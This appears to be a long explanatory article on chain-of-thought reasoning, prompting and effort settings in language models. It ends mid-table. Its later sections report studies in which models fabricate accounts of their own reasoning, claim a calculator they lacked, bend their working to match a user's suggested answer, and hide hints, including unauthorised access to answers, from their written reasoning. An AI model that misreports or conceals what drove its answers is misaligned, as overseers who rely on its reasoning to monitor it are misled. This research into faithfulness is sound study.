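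He, Fan and colleagues let open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, then replaced all of that text with filler and made the models answer immediately. The filler tokens alone clearly weren't enough to preserve accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

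The researchers also shuffled the sentences, which lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered it about as much as erasing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. The model had written the sentences in order, and one of them usually stated the answer by the time the researchers shuffled them, so the model only had to find it. The small drop from shuffling sentences therefore doesn't show that their order is unimportant.

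A test with shortened chains supports this, since Qwen3-32B could do little more than repeat answers it had already worked out in writing. When it could keep only the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024, it solved 33.3% of the problems, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38.3%. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60.0% and 68.3%.

He, Fan and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. Replacing a transformer's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, such as filler or a restatement of the question, limits its accuracy to the best that any constant-depth circuit can reach on the task, however it was trained. They call this limit the task's ceiling. For long series of rotations, the ceiling is about one in 60, the same as guessing. In their experiments, small models that had solved every series fell to between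 1.5% and 1.9% accuracy when the researchers erased their written steps. Qwen3-32B, given a version of the task in words, solved 62% of series of four rotations with its full chain and at most 3% with filler.

The theorem doesn't prove that all reasoning on real problems depends on its content, because nobody knows the ceilings of MATH-500 or AIME. The experiments may also exaggerate the loss. A model trained to answer after a coherent chain of thought was probably never trained with a long block of filler in its place, and it might do better if it had been trained to answer directly. Still, these losses are far larger than the gains researchers have found from adding filler to prompts.

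### What the instruction triggers inside the model

An instruction to think step by step must change something in the network before the model writes its first word. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, looked for this change with sparse autoencoders. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K questions, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with one to reason step by step, and compared its features at the first generated token. They then raised the activations of the features that differed most, one at a time, to see which improved the answers.

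In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one such feature in layer 19. They told the model to answer directly but raised this feature at the first generated token by 15 times its average size. They left everything after that token alone. The last column shows the ceiling on sequential layer steps, which is the average number of tokens multiplied by the model's 32 layers:

| Setup | Accuracy on GSM8K | Average tokens | Ceiling on layer steps |
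|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 24.5% | 17 | 544 |
| Direct prompting with the feature raised | 73.3% | 83 | 2,656 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 79.3% | 234 | 7,488 |

Raising random features from the same layer gave an average accuracy of only 26.1%, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general. He, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models have an internal reasoning mode and that chain-of-thought prompting is only one way to activate it.

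The steered model may have written out its reasoning, so this result doesn't prove that steering can make a model think deeply in silence. The steered answers were almost five times as long as the direct ones. The bakery calculation needs only about 25 tokens, so 83 are enough to write out the working for many grade-school problems. Steering also changed how answers were likely to begin. In one example, the most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". With steering, the most likely one was "Let", which often begins a written solution.

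The simplest explanation is that the feature makes the model start reasoning in writing. The other five models fit this explanation, because their steered answers on GSM8K were all more than four times as long as their direct ones. The experiment would show silent thought only if the feature improved answers that the model gives in its first token. It does show that the usual chain of thought contains a lot of unnecessary text, since Llama 3.1 8B got most of the benefit with about a third of the tokens.

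Length alone doesn't make chain-of-thought answers accurate. When He, Xiong and colleagues suppressed the reasoning features in another model during chain-of-thought prompting, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its answers stayed about as long. Either the features affect the quality of the written steps, or suppressing them damages the model in some other way. Neither explanation implies that the model reasons without writing.

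It is also unclear how much ordinary prompts rely on this feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature was more active under chain-of-thought prompting than under direct prompting, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Its activity had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct. Increasing the feature's activity can make the model start a written solution, but the model probably has other ways to start one.

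Other instructions, including "Think carefully before answering" and "Solve the problem carefully", activated the same feature and led to about the same accuracy on GSM8K as the step-by-step instruction. Plausibly, an instruction to think deeply makes an ordinary model more likely to begin with "Let" than with a number, and the steps it then writes improve its accuracy.

### The falls on graduate-level science questions

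On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, He, Xiong and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting made all six models worse:

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Average tokens with chain of thought (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.9% | 19.7% | 495 ± 41 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8% | 18.8% | 510 ± 12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7% | 15.6% | 508 ± 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% | 20.7% | 423 ± 98 |
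| Gemma 3 12B | 32.3% | 24.4% | 404 ± 133 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.8% | 26.2% | 291 ± 219 |

The most likely cause is a limit on answer length. He, Xiong and colleagues don't mention one, but three of the average lengths are just below 512, a common limit. Those three models' answers hardly vary in length, though answers to difficult questions would vary much more without a limit. The same models have the largest falls. Most of the models scored below the 25% or so that guessing would give with four options per question. This would make sense if the limit cut off many answers before the model had chosen an option.

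A later test by the same researchers supports this explanation. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,573 tokens per GPQA question, and its accuracy was 42.9%, up from 34.3% with direct prompting. It is a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the limit caused the falls in accuracy. But the results in the table are poor evidence that written reasoning harms performance on science questions.

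A limit on output length would also affect some of the GSM8K results. Qwen3-4B's solutions averaged 421 tokens, with a standard deviation of 101, and many may have been cut off. If so, its score of 61.1% with chain-of-thought prompting is too low, and the finding that steering does almost as well (60.0%) is weaker than it seems. Llama 3.1 8B's solutions averaged 234 tokens, and most were short enough to finish.

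### Four methods compared

A reasoning model gains serial steps in the same way as an ordinary model that follows a step-by-step instruction, but training has taught it when to write them and how to use them. Von Recum and colleagues, for example, asked models to find the first mistake in a written solution. On a word-sorting task, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found the mistake 50.8% of the time and the ordinary version 2.8%. On multi-step arithmetic, both found it about 76% of the time.

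The table compares the methods for an ordinary transformer, without loops:

| Method | Serial steps before the answer | Parallel positions after the question | Visible text | Evidence of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt, answered at once | One forward pass, as without the prompt | None if the prompt comes first; one per prompt token if it comes last | The answer only | Changes style and choice of task; no good evidence of deeper problem-solving |
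| Filler tokens | Still about one forward pass | One per filler token | Dots, numbers or other filler | Mixed: DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, but some models gained nothing |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Up to one more pass per written token | One per written token | Written steps, then the answer | Strong for mathematics and symbolic tasks (average gains of 12 to 14 points), slight for most others |
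| Reasoning model | Up to one more pass per written token, often for thousands of tokens | One per written token | A long chain of thought, which the product may hide or summarise, then the answer | Strong for mathematics; mixed for factual questions, where GPT-5 gained 21 points on SimpleQA and Claude Sonnet 4 gained three |

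## Whether instructions to think harder improve answers

An instruction to think harder helps most when it gets a model to write out reasoning it would otherwise have skipped. Many current models write out their reasoning anyway, so the instruction often adds little. A structured prompt can also improve an answer by supplying facts or requirements missing from the question, and people easily mistake this improvement for deeper thought.

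### Asking the same question 100 times

A phrase in a prompt that improves one answer may have no effect on another. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 1* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older, non-reasoning OpenAI models. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions on which people with a doctorate in the subject score 65%.

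The models answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts. The standard prompt ended with an instruction to reply in a fixed format ("The correct answer is …"), which another version left out. The other two prompts opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", apparently also without the format instruction. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token every time, but the answers still varied from one attempt to the next. For GPT-4o, these are the approximate shares of questions that met each standard:

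| Prompt | Right in all 100 attempts | Right in at least 90 | Right in at least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With format instruction | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Without it | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| Polite | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| Commanding | 22% | 33% | 49% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important. But the last column hardly changes, so the format instruction made GPT-4o more consistent on questions it could already answer and helped it solve few others. Perhaps a model with no fixed format explains its answer differently each time, and some explanations lead it to a wrong answer.

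Politeness had large effects on GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions, but they cancelled out across all 198. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "please" than with "I order you" on one question, and 63 points less often on another. With 100 attempts per prompt, differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. When a model is close to undecided, any change of wording can make its answer better or worse, so a better answer to one question is little evidence that a phrase helps in general.

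### Models that reason without being asked

The Wharton group then tested the instruction to think step by step. In non-reasoning models, it raised average accuracy slightly, mainly in older or smaller models that didn't already write out steps. It also made answers more variable, so models sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy but used considerably more time and tokens.

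These gains are much smaller than the largest ones that Sprague and colleagues found for chain-of-thought prompting. The choice of questions explains part of the difference, since written steps help most with mathematics. The comparison condition also matters, because if a model already works through a question in writing without being told to, adding "think step by step" changes little.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often this happens. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the thinking mode switched off or at its minimum. Another model judged whether the text before each answer contained at least one step of reasoning, and five human annotators agreed with it 98.8% of the time on average. The researchers also tried telling the models to give the final answer directly, without any reasoning:

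| Type of question | Answers with written reasoning, thinking off | The same, when told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% |

Current models almost always use a chain of thought when asked an open-ended mathematics question, even with thinking switched off. An instruction not to reason lowered accuracy on these questions by about 15 points on average in the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely. Accuracy stayed at around 85% on yes-or-no questions, where the models had written little reasoning even without the instruction.

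Lei and colleagues also added "Think step by step." with the thinking mode off. Many models then wrote out reasoning even for yes-or-no questions, though GPT-5.4 mostly gave only the answer on these and on multiple-choice questions. Such an instruction clearly can change what a model does, and it can change the most on questions the model would otherwise have answered immediately.

### Expert personas

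Many structured prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested this on 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question four times: with no role, with a general instruction such as "You are an expert economist", and with a more detailed role selected from a set of 38 in two different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them:

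| Rating | No role | General expert | Role chosen by text similarity | Role chosen by similarity, then by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Average of six ratings | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

The personas made answers seem more expert and harder to read, but no more accurate. "Expertise depth" is a judgement about the text, and automated judges tend to favour longer answers. The answers with detailed roles were substantially longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues didn't hold length constant, so length may explain some of the increase in expertise depth.

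Personas helped slightly when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, where a cardiologist's caution is useful. The plain prompt did better when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. All of these differences are small and come from one answering model and one judge.

Earlier findings on personas are mixed. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which role prompts improved reasoning, but they also cite Zheng and colleagues, who found that personas in system prompts don't reliably improve answers to factual questions. Usama and Chang found that personas altered about half the layers in their models, so a prompt can evidently change a lot inside a network without making its answers more accurate.

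### What structured prompts supply

Structured prompts are more likely to help when they contain information the model needs. If someone asks only for a summary of a lease, the model has to guess who will read it and what matters to them. A longer prompt might specify that the summary is for the tenant and should cover deadlines and penalties in a table. The answer will probably be more useful, even if the model doesn't process the lease any more deeply.

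*Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares three versions of each prompt. The first was short and could leave out details of the task. The second was rewritten with a checklist that covered points such as the format of the answer. In the third, the model asked one to three questions before it answered. The paper also cites earlier findings that structured prompts reduce the number of revisions people need. Better results in such a test would be a good reason to write fuller prompts, but they wouldn't show that the structure made the model think harder, because fuller prompts also contain more information.

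Prompt length alone is a poor explanation for the gains. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that studies of longer system prompts have found improvements, inconsistent effects and declines. *ESPO* (2026) tests length more directly, using software that automatically rewrites prompts to improve a model's score. When researchers limited the length of prompts from an existing program, GEPA, the prompts became 38% shorter and average accuracy stayed at about 71%. The researchers' own program diagnosed the model's errors before choosing rules. Its prompts were shorter still, at about 1,000 characters compared with 1,900, and accuracy was 74.7%. The comparison with the length limit used a single run, so a difference of a few points is uncertain, but it suggests that a few rules aimed at the model's actual mistakes improve accuracy more than many general ones.

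Researchers can test whether a prompt's guidance helps, rather than just its length, by comparing it with a control prompt that is at least as long but lacks the guidance. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes such a control for a task in which models rate how persuasive an argument is. The tested prompts explained specific persuasion strategies. For the control, the researchers left out the strategies, padded a generic prompt until it was longer than the tested prompts, and had GPT-5 write five paraphrases so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording. If the prompts with strategies still do better, their length can't be the reason.

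None of these studies tested a long prompt that only prescribes a manner of thinking, as Maharshi's contemplation prompt does. Such a prompt adds no details about the task, so most of the benefits described here wouldn't apply to it.

### One question under four conditions

A question that Lei and colleagues used shows how to test a structured prompt properly. The task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. If the width is *w*, Pythagoras' theorem gives *w*² + (2*w*)² = 125, so *w* is 5, the length is 10 and the area is 50.

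The plain prompt contains only the question. The structured prompt first tells the model to act as an expert mathematician, identify what is given, choose a method, carry it out and check the result. It doesn't mention Pythagoras. Suppose researchers try both prompts on 100 questions of this kind, once with an immediate answer and once with room to write out the reasoning, and get these invented scores:

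| | Answered at once | With room to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40 | 80 |
| Structured prompt | 41 | 82 |

- Plain and structured, both answered at once (40 and 41): the only difference is the wording, so this comparison isolates what the prompt does without written steps. It is the test of silent deeper thinking.
- Structured at once and structured with room (41 and 82): the instructions are the same, so the gain comes from the text the model writes before its answer.
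- Plain and structured, both with room (80 and 82): this isolates whether the prescribed stages improve on the reasoning that the model would have written anyway.
- Plain at once and structured with room (40 and 82): this mixes both effects. Someone who looked only at these two scores would credit the prompt with 42 points, although the plain prompt gains 40 of them when the model has room to reason.

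If the structured prompt comes after the question, the comparison of immediate answers also needs a control with neutral filler. The researchers should use many questions and try each several times, because the Wharton results show how much a single answer can depend on incidental wording.

Telling a model not to reason does not always make it answer at once. When Lei and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the rectangle question, with thinking turned off and an instruction not to reason, it still wrote out the whole calculation before answering "50". A researcher who relied on the instruction would have been comparing one chain of thought with another. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues also began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box for the result, and Qwen3-32B immediately filled in 50. It can evidently solve this problem without written steps, so the question is too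 easy to show whether they help it.

Across all the open-ended mathematics questions, beginning the reply this way cut the average accuracy of four models from 83.8% to 32.8%. It fell by 17.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 9.2 points on yes-or-no questions. These figures probably exaggerate how much answering at once lowers accuracy, because some models left the box empty or gave a corrected answer after it, which got no credit.

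The form of a question also affects accuracy. Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions in other forms and tested Qwen3-32B on them with thinking off. The model got 77.8% right with the original options, 78.9% when it judged whether a proposed answer was correct, and 52.6% when it had to produce the number itself. Guessing would get 50% on the yes-or-no questions, so the similar scores on the first two forms don't show equal skill. But the large drop from multiple-choice to open-ended questions shows how much a prompt can help by listing possible answers.

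### Setting the amount of reasoning

Most AI companies now let users directly control how much a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, summarises the options. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini models have a thinking level. With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced a system that sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons longer, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. A prompt could therefore get a more careful answer because the system sent it to a different model.

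In other cases, the setting reaches the model as text. According to OpenAI's guide to its open gpt-oss models, the line "Reasoning: high" belongs in the system message, which is separate from the developer's own instructions. The models reason at a medium level by default. The line works because OpenAI trained gpt-oss on this format. The same words in an ordinary user message may still have some effect, but only as an instruction like any other. Chen and colleagues found lower deep-thinking ratios at higher reasoning levels, which fits the idea that the setting mainly makes the model write more.

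Claude's effort setting has five levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and says the setting changes the text the software assembles for the model. This suggests that Claude, too, learned in training to respond to the setting. At lower levels, Claude still thinks about difficult problems, but less than at higher levels.

According to Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude's effort setting affects not only how much the model thinks but also how many files it reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it reports back. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, warns developers that the OpenAI and Gemini settings are different because they mainly limit how much the model thinks. When a higher effort level improves Claude's work on a program, the reason may be that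 Claude ran more tests.

Older Claude models had a thinking budget, a number of tokens that developers set for the model's reasoning. Anthropic has been phasing these budgets out. Amazon's AWS documentation lists them as deprecated for Claude Opus 4.6 and unavailable for Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons within its effort level.

### The history of "ultrathink"

Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, add the word "ultrathink" to their prompts to make Claude think as hard as it can. The word has worked in several ways:

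- In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Code*, drew attention to a tip in Anthropic's documentation. "Think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" each gave Claude a larger thinking budget. Willison wondered whether the model or the tool recognised the words, and looked at the tool's code to find out.
- Decode Claude's *UltraThink is Dead. Long Live Extended Thinking* shows a simplified version of that code. If the prompt contained "ultrathink", the software set the budget to 31,999 tokens. By the time of the article, Anthropic had deprecated the keyword.
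- In March 2026, the keyword returned in a new version of the tool, according to ClaudeWorld's *Claude Code v2.1.68* (2026).
- In its current form, described in Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the keyword makes Claude Code add an instruction to the text that Claude receives. If the user types it in the terminal, the tool can also raise the effort level to "xhigh", the second highest, for that turn. The word appears in rainbow colours when this will happen.

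The word "ultrathink" never had to mean anything special to the model, because the software around the model recognised it and changed something else. In another program, it would be ordinary text. Claude Code now treats "think hard" as ordinary text too, although in 2025 that phrase increased the thinking budget.

Ordinary text can still influence how much a model thinks. Anthropic notes that users can ask Claude to think more or less often, and that Claude responds within its effort level. Claude is following an instruction, as it would a request for a shorter answer. Whether the words work through software, through training on a particular setting or as a normal request, the model usually writes more reasoning tokens.

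### What the companies advise

The companies treat the amount of reasoning as a trade-off between quality, speed and cost. *Exstill* cites OpenAI's guidance that lower effort favours speed and uses fewer tokens, and Google's guidance that the lowest thinking level in Gemini minimises delay and cost. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, so an unnecessary instruction to think longer can cost money.

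Anthropic advises users to raise the effort level "rather than prompting around it" if Claude Opus 4.7 reasons too superficially about a complex problem. Users who need to keep effort low for speed can add a sentence telling Claude that the task needs careful, multi-step reasoning. Anthropic therefore expects such a sentence to help, but as a second choice.

More effort isn't always better. Anthropic recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at "high", since that level already provides most of the gain in capability and higher levels help unevenly. The level names also don't mean the same thing in every model. In Anthropic's own tests on coding and office work, Opus 5.5 at "medium" did at least as well as Opus 5 at "high". Anthropic advises users to compare several levels on their own tasks.

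Too much checking can make an answer worse. Anthropic warns that at an excessive effort level, a model may reach the correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it. Ordinary models have a similar problem when they try to correct themselves without outside help. A prompt that demands repeated self-criticism could have the same effect, particularly if it requires the model to find a fault. A calculator, a test suite or a source to compare against helps by giving the model new information to check its answer with.

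Anthropic tells users of the Fable models in Claude Code to describe the outcome they want and let the model plan the steps. It says they usually don't need to remind the model to test or check its work. Anthropic's tips for extended thinking, which concerned different models, gave users more reason to write a long procedure.

Users still need to write good prompts. Anthropic says that the effort level in Fable 5.2 barely changes the length of replies, and that users should control length and tone through the prompt. The effort level determines roughly how much the model reasons, while the prompt supplies information the model wouldn't otherwise have, such as the purpose of the task, its limits and what a finished answer should look like.

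### Instructions about the chain of thought itself

Structured prompts often prescribe how a model should reason as well as how much. In a March 2026 study, researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested how well reasoning models follow such instructions. They took problems from established tests and added a rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lower-case letters or, for a genetics question, avoiding the word "chromosome".

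The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the models followed rules about their reasoning from 0.1% of the time (DeepSeek R1) to 36.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), with most below 10%. When the rules applied to the final output, the same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3%. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives a lower maximum of 15.4%, but that figure covers only the models that were at the frontier at the time.

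The models usually understood the rule. GPT-5.2, which was supposed to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake in its chain of thought and then used the word four more times. Larger open models complied somewhat more than smaller ones, but compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small model. A plausible reason is that this training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it follows a requested style, though OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know why compliance is so low.

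GPT-6 Astra's results on similar instructions suggest that newer models may comply more often. The rules in the study were also mostly arbitrary restrictions on wording. A model might more easily follow an instruction that helps with the problem, such as one to check the units in a physics calculation. The effort settings show that training can make the amount of reasoning adjustable.

For most models in the study, though, a style rule affected the final answer far more than it affected the reasoning before it. A reasoning model prompted to work through five named stages may use all five as headings in its answer even if its chain of thought didn't follow them.

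## When written reasoning does not reflect the computation

A model can describe careful thinking that never took place, because it learned from many descriptions of careful thinking. People explaining how they reached a conclusion tend to list the options, admit doubts and say what changed their minds. A model trained to predict such passages can produce them on request, whether or not its computation matches the description. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately a written explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

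Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. In the last one, it wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the rhythm until it felt right. The model couldn't read anything aloud, and because it wasn't a reasoning model, it had no written draft to revise. Comșa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating how people describe their own writing.

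Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, a habit that also comes mostly from the text they were trained on. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed the word through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its low starting score was partly due to the prompt format, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on other models' written reasoning adopted the word, though they had started without it.

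A model can therefore learn to write "wait" by copying, and it does not need to learn this to become much better at mathematics. A user can also request this style of writing in a prompt, and Maharshi's contemplation prompt supplies the phrases.

### A claim to have weighed five perspectives

Suppose a user asks a model whether a town should close its main street to cars. The prompt includes an instruction to weigh five perspectives and revise its first view before answering. The reply begins, "I weighed five perspectives and revised my view. The town should close the street at weekends."

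This could be true if the product uses a reasoning model and hides its chain of thought. The hidden text might contain five perspectives and a change of mind. Here we assume thinking mode is off and the model generated no tokens before the word "I".

A lot of processing can still happen in the forward pass that produces "I". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called circuit tracing to study such processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, traced which features influenced which, and tested the result by suppressing features in the original model. In one prompt, they described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although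 the prompt didn't name it. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time. Claude answered visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

In the same way, the model could have represented the interests of shopkeepers, residents and drivers at once, and several of these could have influenced its recommendation. Its provisional prediction could also have changed from one layer to the next. But it can't have written down a first view, read it back as input and revised it, because there was no text. Five deliberations, each building on the one before, would have had to fit into a single pass through the layers.

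The opening sentence does take about ten tokens, and the model could use those positions to work on the question silently, as some models do with filler. But the model would be doing that work after it had begun to report it as done, and nothing would make it consider exactly five perspectives. The number more likely comes from the prompt. A user could check by asking for nine perspectives instead. If the reply then begins "I weighed nine perspectives" and makes the same recommendation, the model probably copied the number.

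A true report is possible in principle, since later positions can draw on the stored vectors of earlier ones. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In an example they think qualifies, Gemini 1.0 Pro ran at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, and estimated from its own consistent answers that its temperature was "relatively low". The temperature had helped to cause the estimate by shaping the text the estimate was based on. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which the network has to use some of the same internal machinery both to make a decision and to report it.

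Experiments have found some self-knowledge of this sort, but not enough to support the claim about five perspectives. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a study that trained models on 5,000 example choices, generated from random preferences that the examples never stated. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each attribute correlated with the true weights at about 0.5. But the models may have retrieved a fact about these preferences stored during training, rather than observed their decisions as they happened. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey planted concepts in models' activations and found that the models could report them to a limited extent. The models also added details that nobody could verify, which they may have made up.

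In the reply about the street, the model describes steps that it never carried out. A model can also leave out what drove its answer, or write out steps when the answer is already settled. The evidence for each of these failures is different, and each has different implications for whether written reasoning is useful.

### Reporting steps that never ran

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word. Inside the network, one route estimated the sum at around 92. In parallel, another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. The model combined the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

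The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". This is the method schools teach, and it gives 95. The explanation is therefore a sound argument for the answer, but it does not accurately describe what the network did.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanations of arithmetic don't match its computation because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but it had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without such a guide, and nothing in training forced the two to match.

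Other models don't appear to carry the one either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a spiral. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these spirals with what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

Circuit tracing has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their stand-in reproduces the original network imperfectly, so the method could miss a carrying step. But they showed that the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. The same feature was active when Claude had to predict the year of a journal volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18.

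In another test, Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and think Claude was guessing, though they acknowledge that their method could have missed a calculation.

### Leaving out what drove the answer

In a second version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards. It divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine, as if it had calculated the cosine itself. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its working to arrive at the new one. In a similar test with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes wrote a few doubts along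 the way.

Researchers had found this kind of omission before they could trace it inside a model. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method that most later faithfulness tests use.

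In 2025, Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

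The chains that omitted the hint were on average considerably longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Further training on hard mathematics and programming problems at first made the models mention the hint more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

Anthropic then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings its written reasoning revealed this less than 2% of the time. In one example, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

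These rates vary among reasoning models. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on how researchers score the texts. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. A chain that mentions the professor once and then argues from chemistry could reasonably be counted as disclosure or not. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but no plausible scoring method would show complete disclosure.

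Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are much shorter and omit most of the chain's content. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

A chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer and still be accurate in what it includes. For example, a model can use written steps to narrow the answer to two options, then choose between them because of the professor's remark. The chain shows steps the model actually used but leaves out what determined the final choice.

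### Writing steps after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also be honest about every fact it contains and still come too late to influence the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to find out which option the model would finally choose, in three ways:

- They trained a probe to predict the final choice from the model's activations over all the text so far.
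- They interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it already indicated a final answer.

If the probe and the forced answer are right long before Gemini can identify the answer from the text, the model has settled on an option without writing it down. Boppana and colleagues call the text in between performative. They explain it by training, which rewards correct answers but does little to make a model stop writing once it has one.

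To measure the effect, they compared how fast accuracy rose along the chain for the probe and for Gemini, and did the same for the forced answers and Gemini. A gap near zero means that the text and the model's internal state moved towards the answer together:

| Model and test | Gap, probe and Gemini | Gap, forced answer and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
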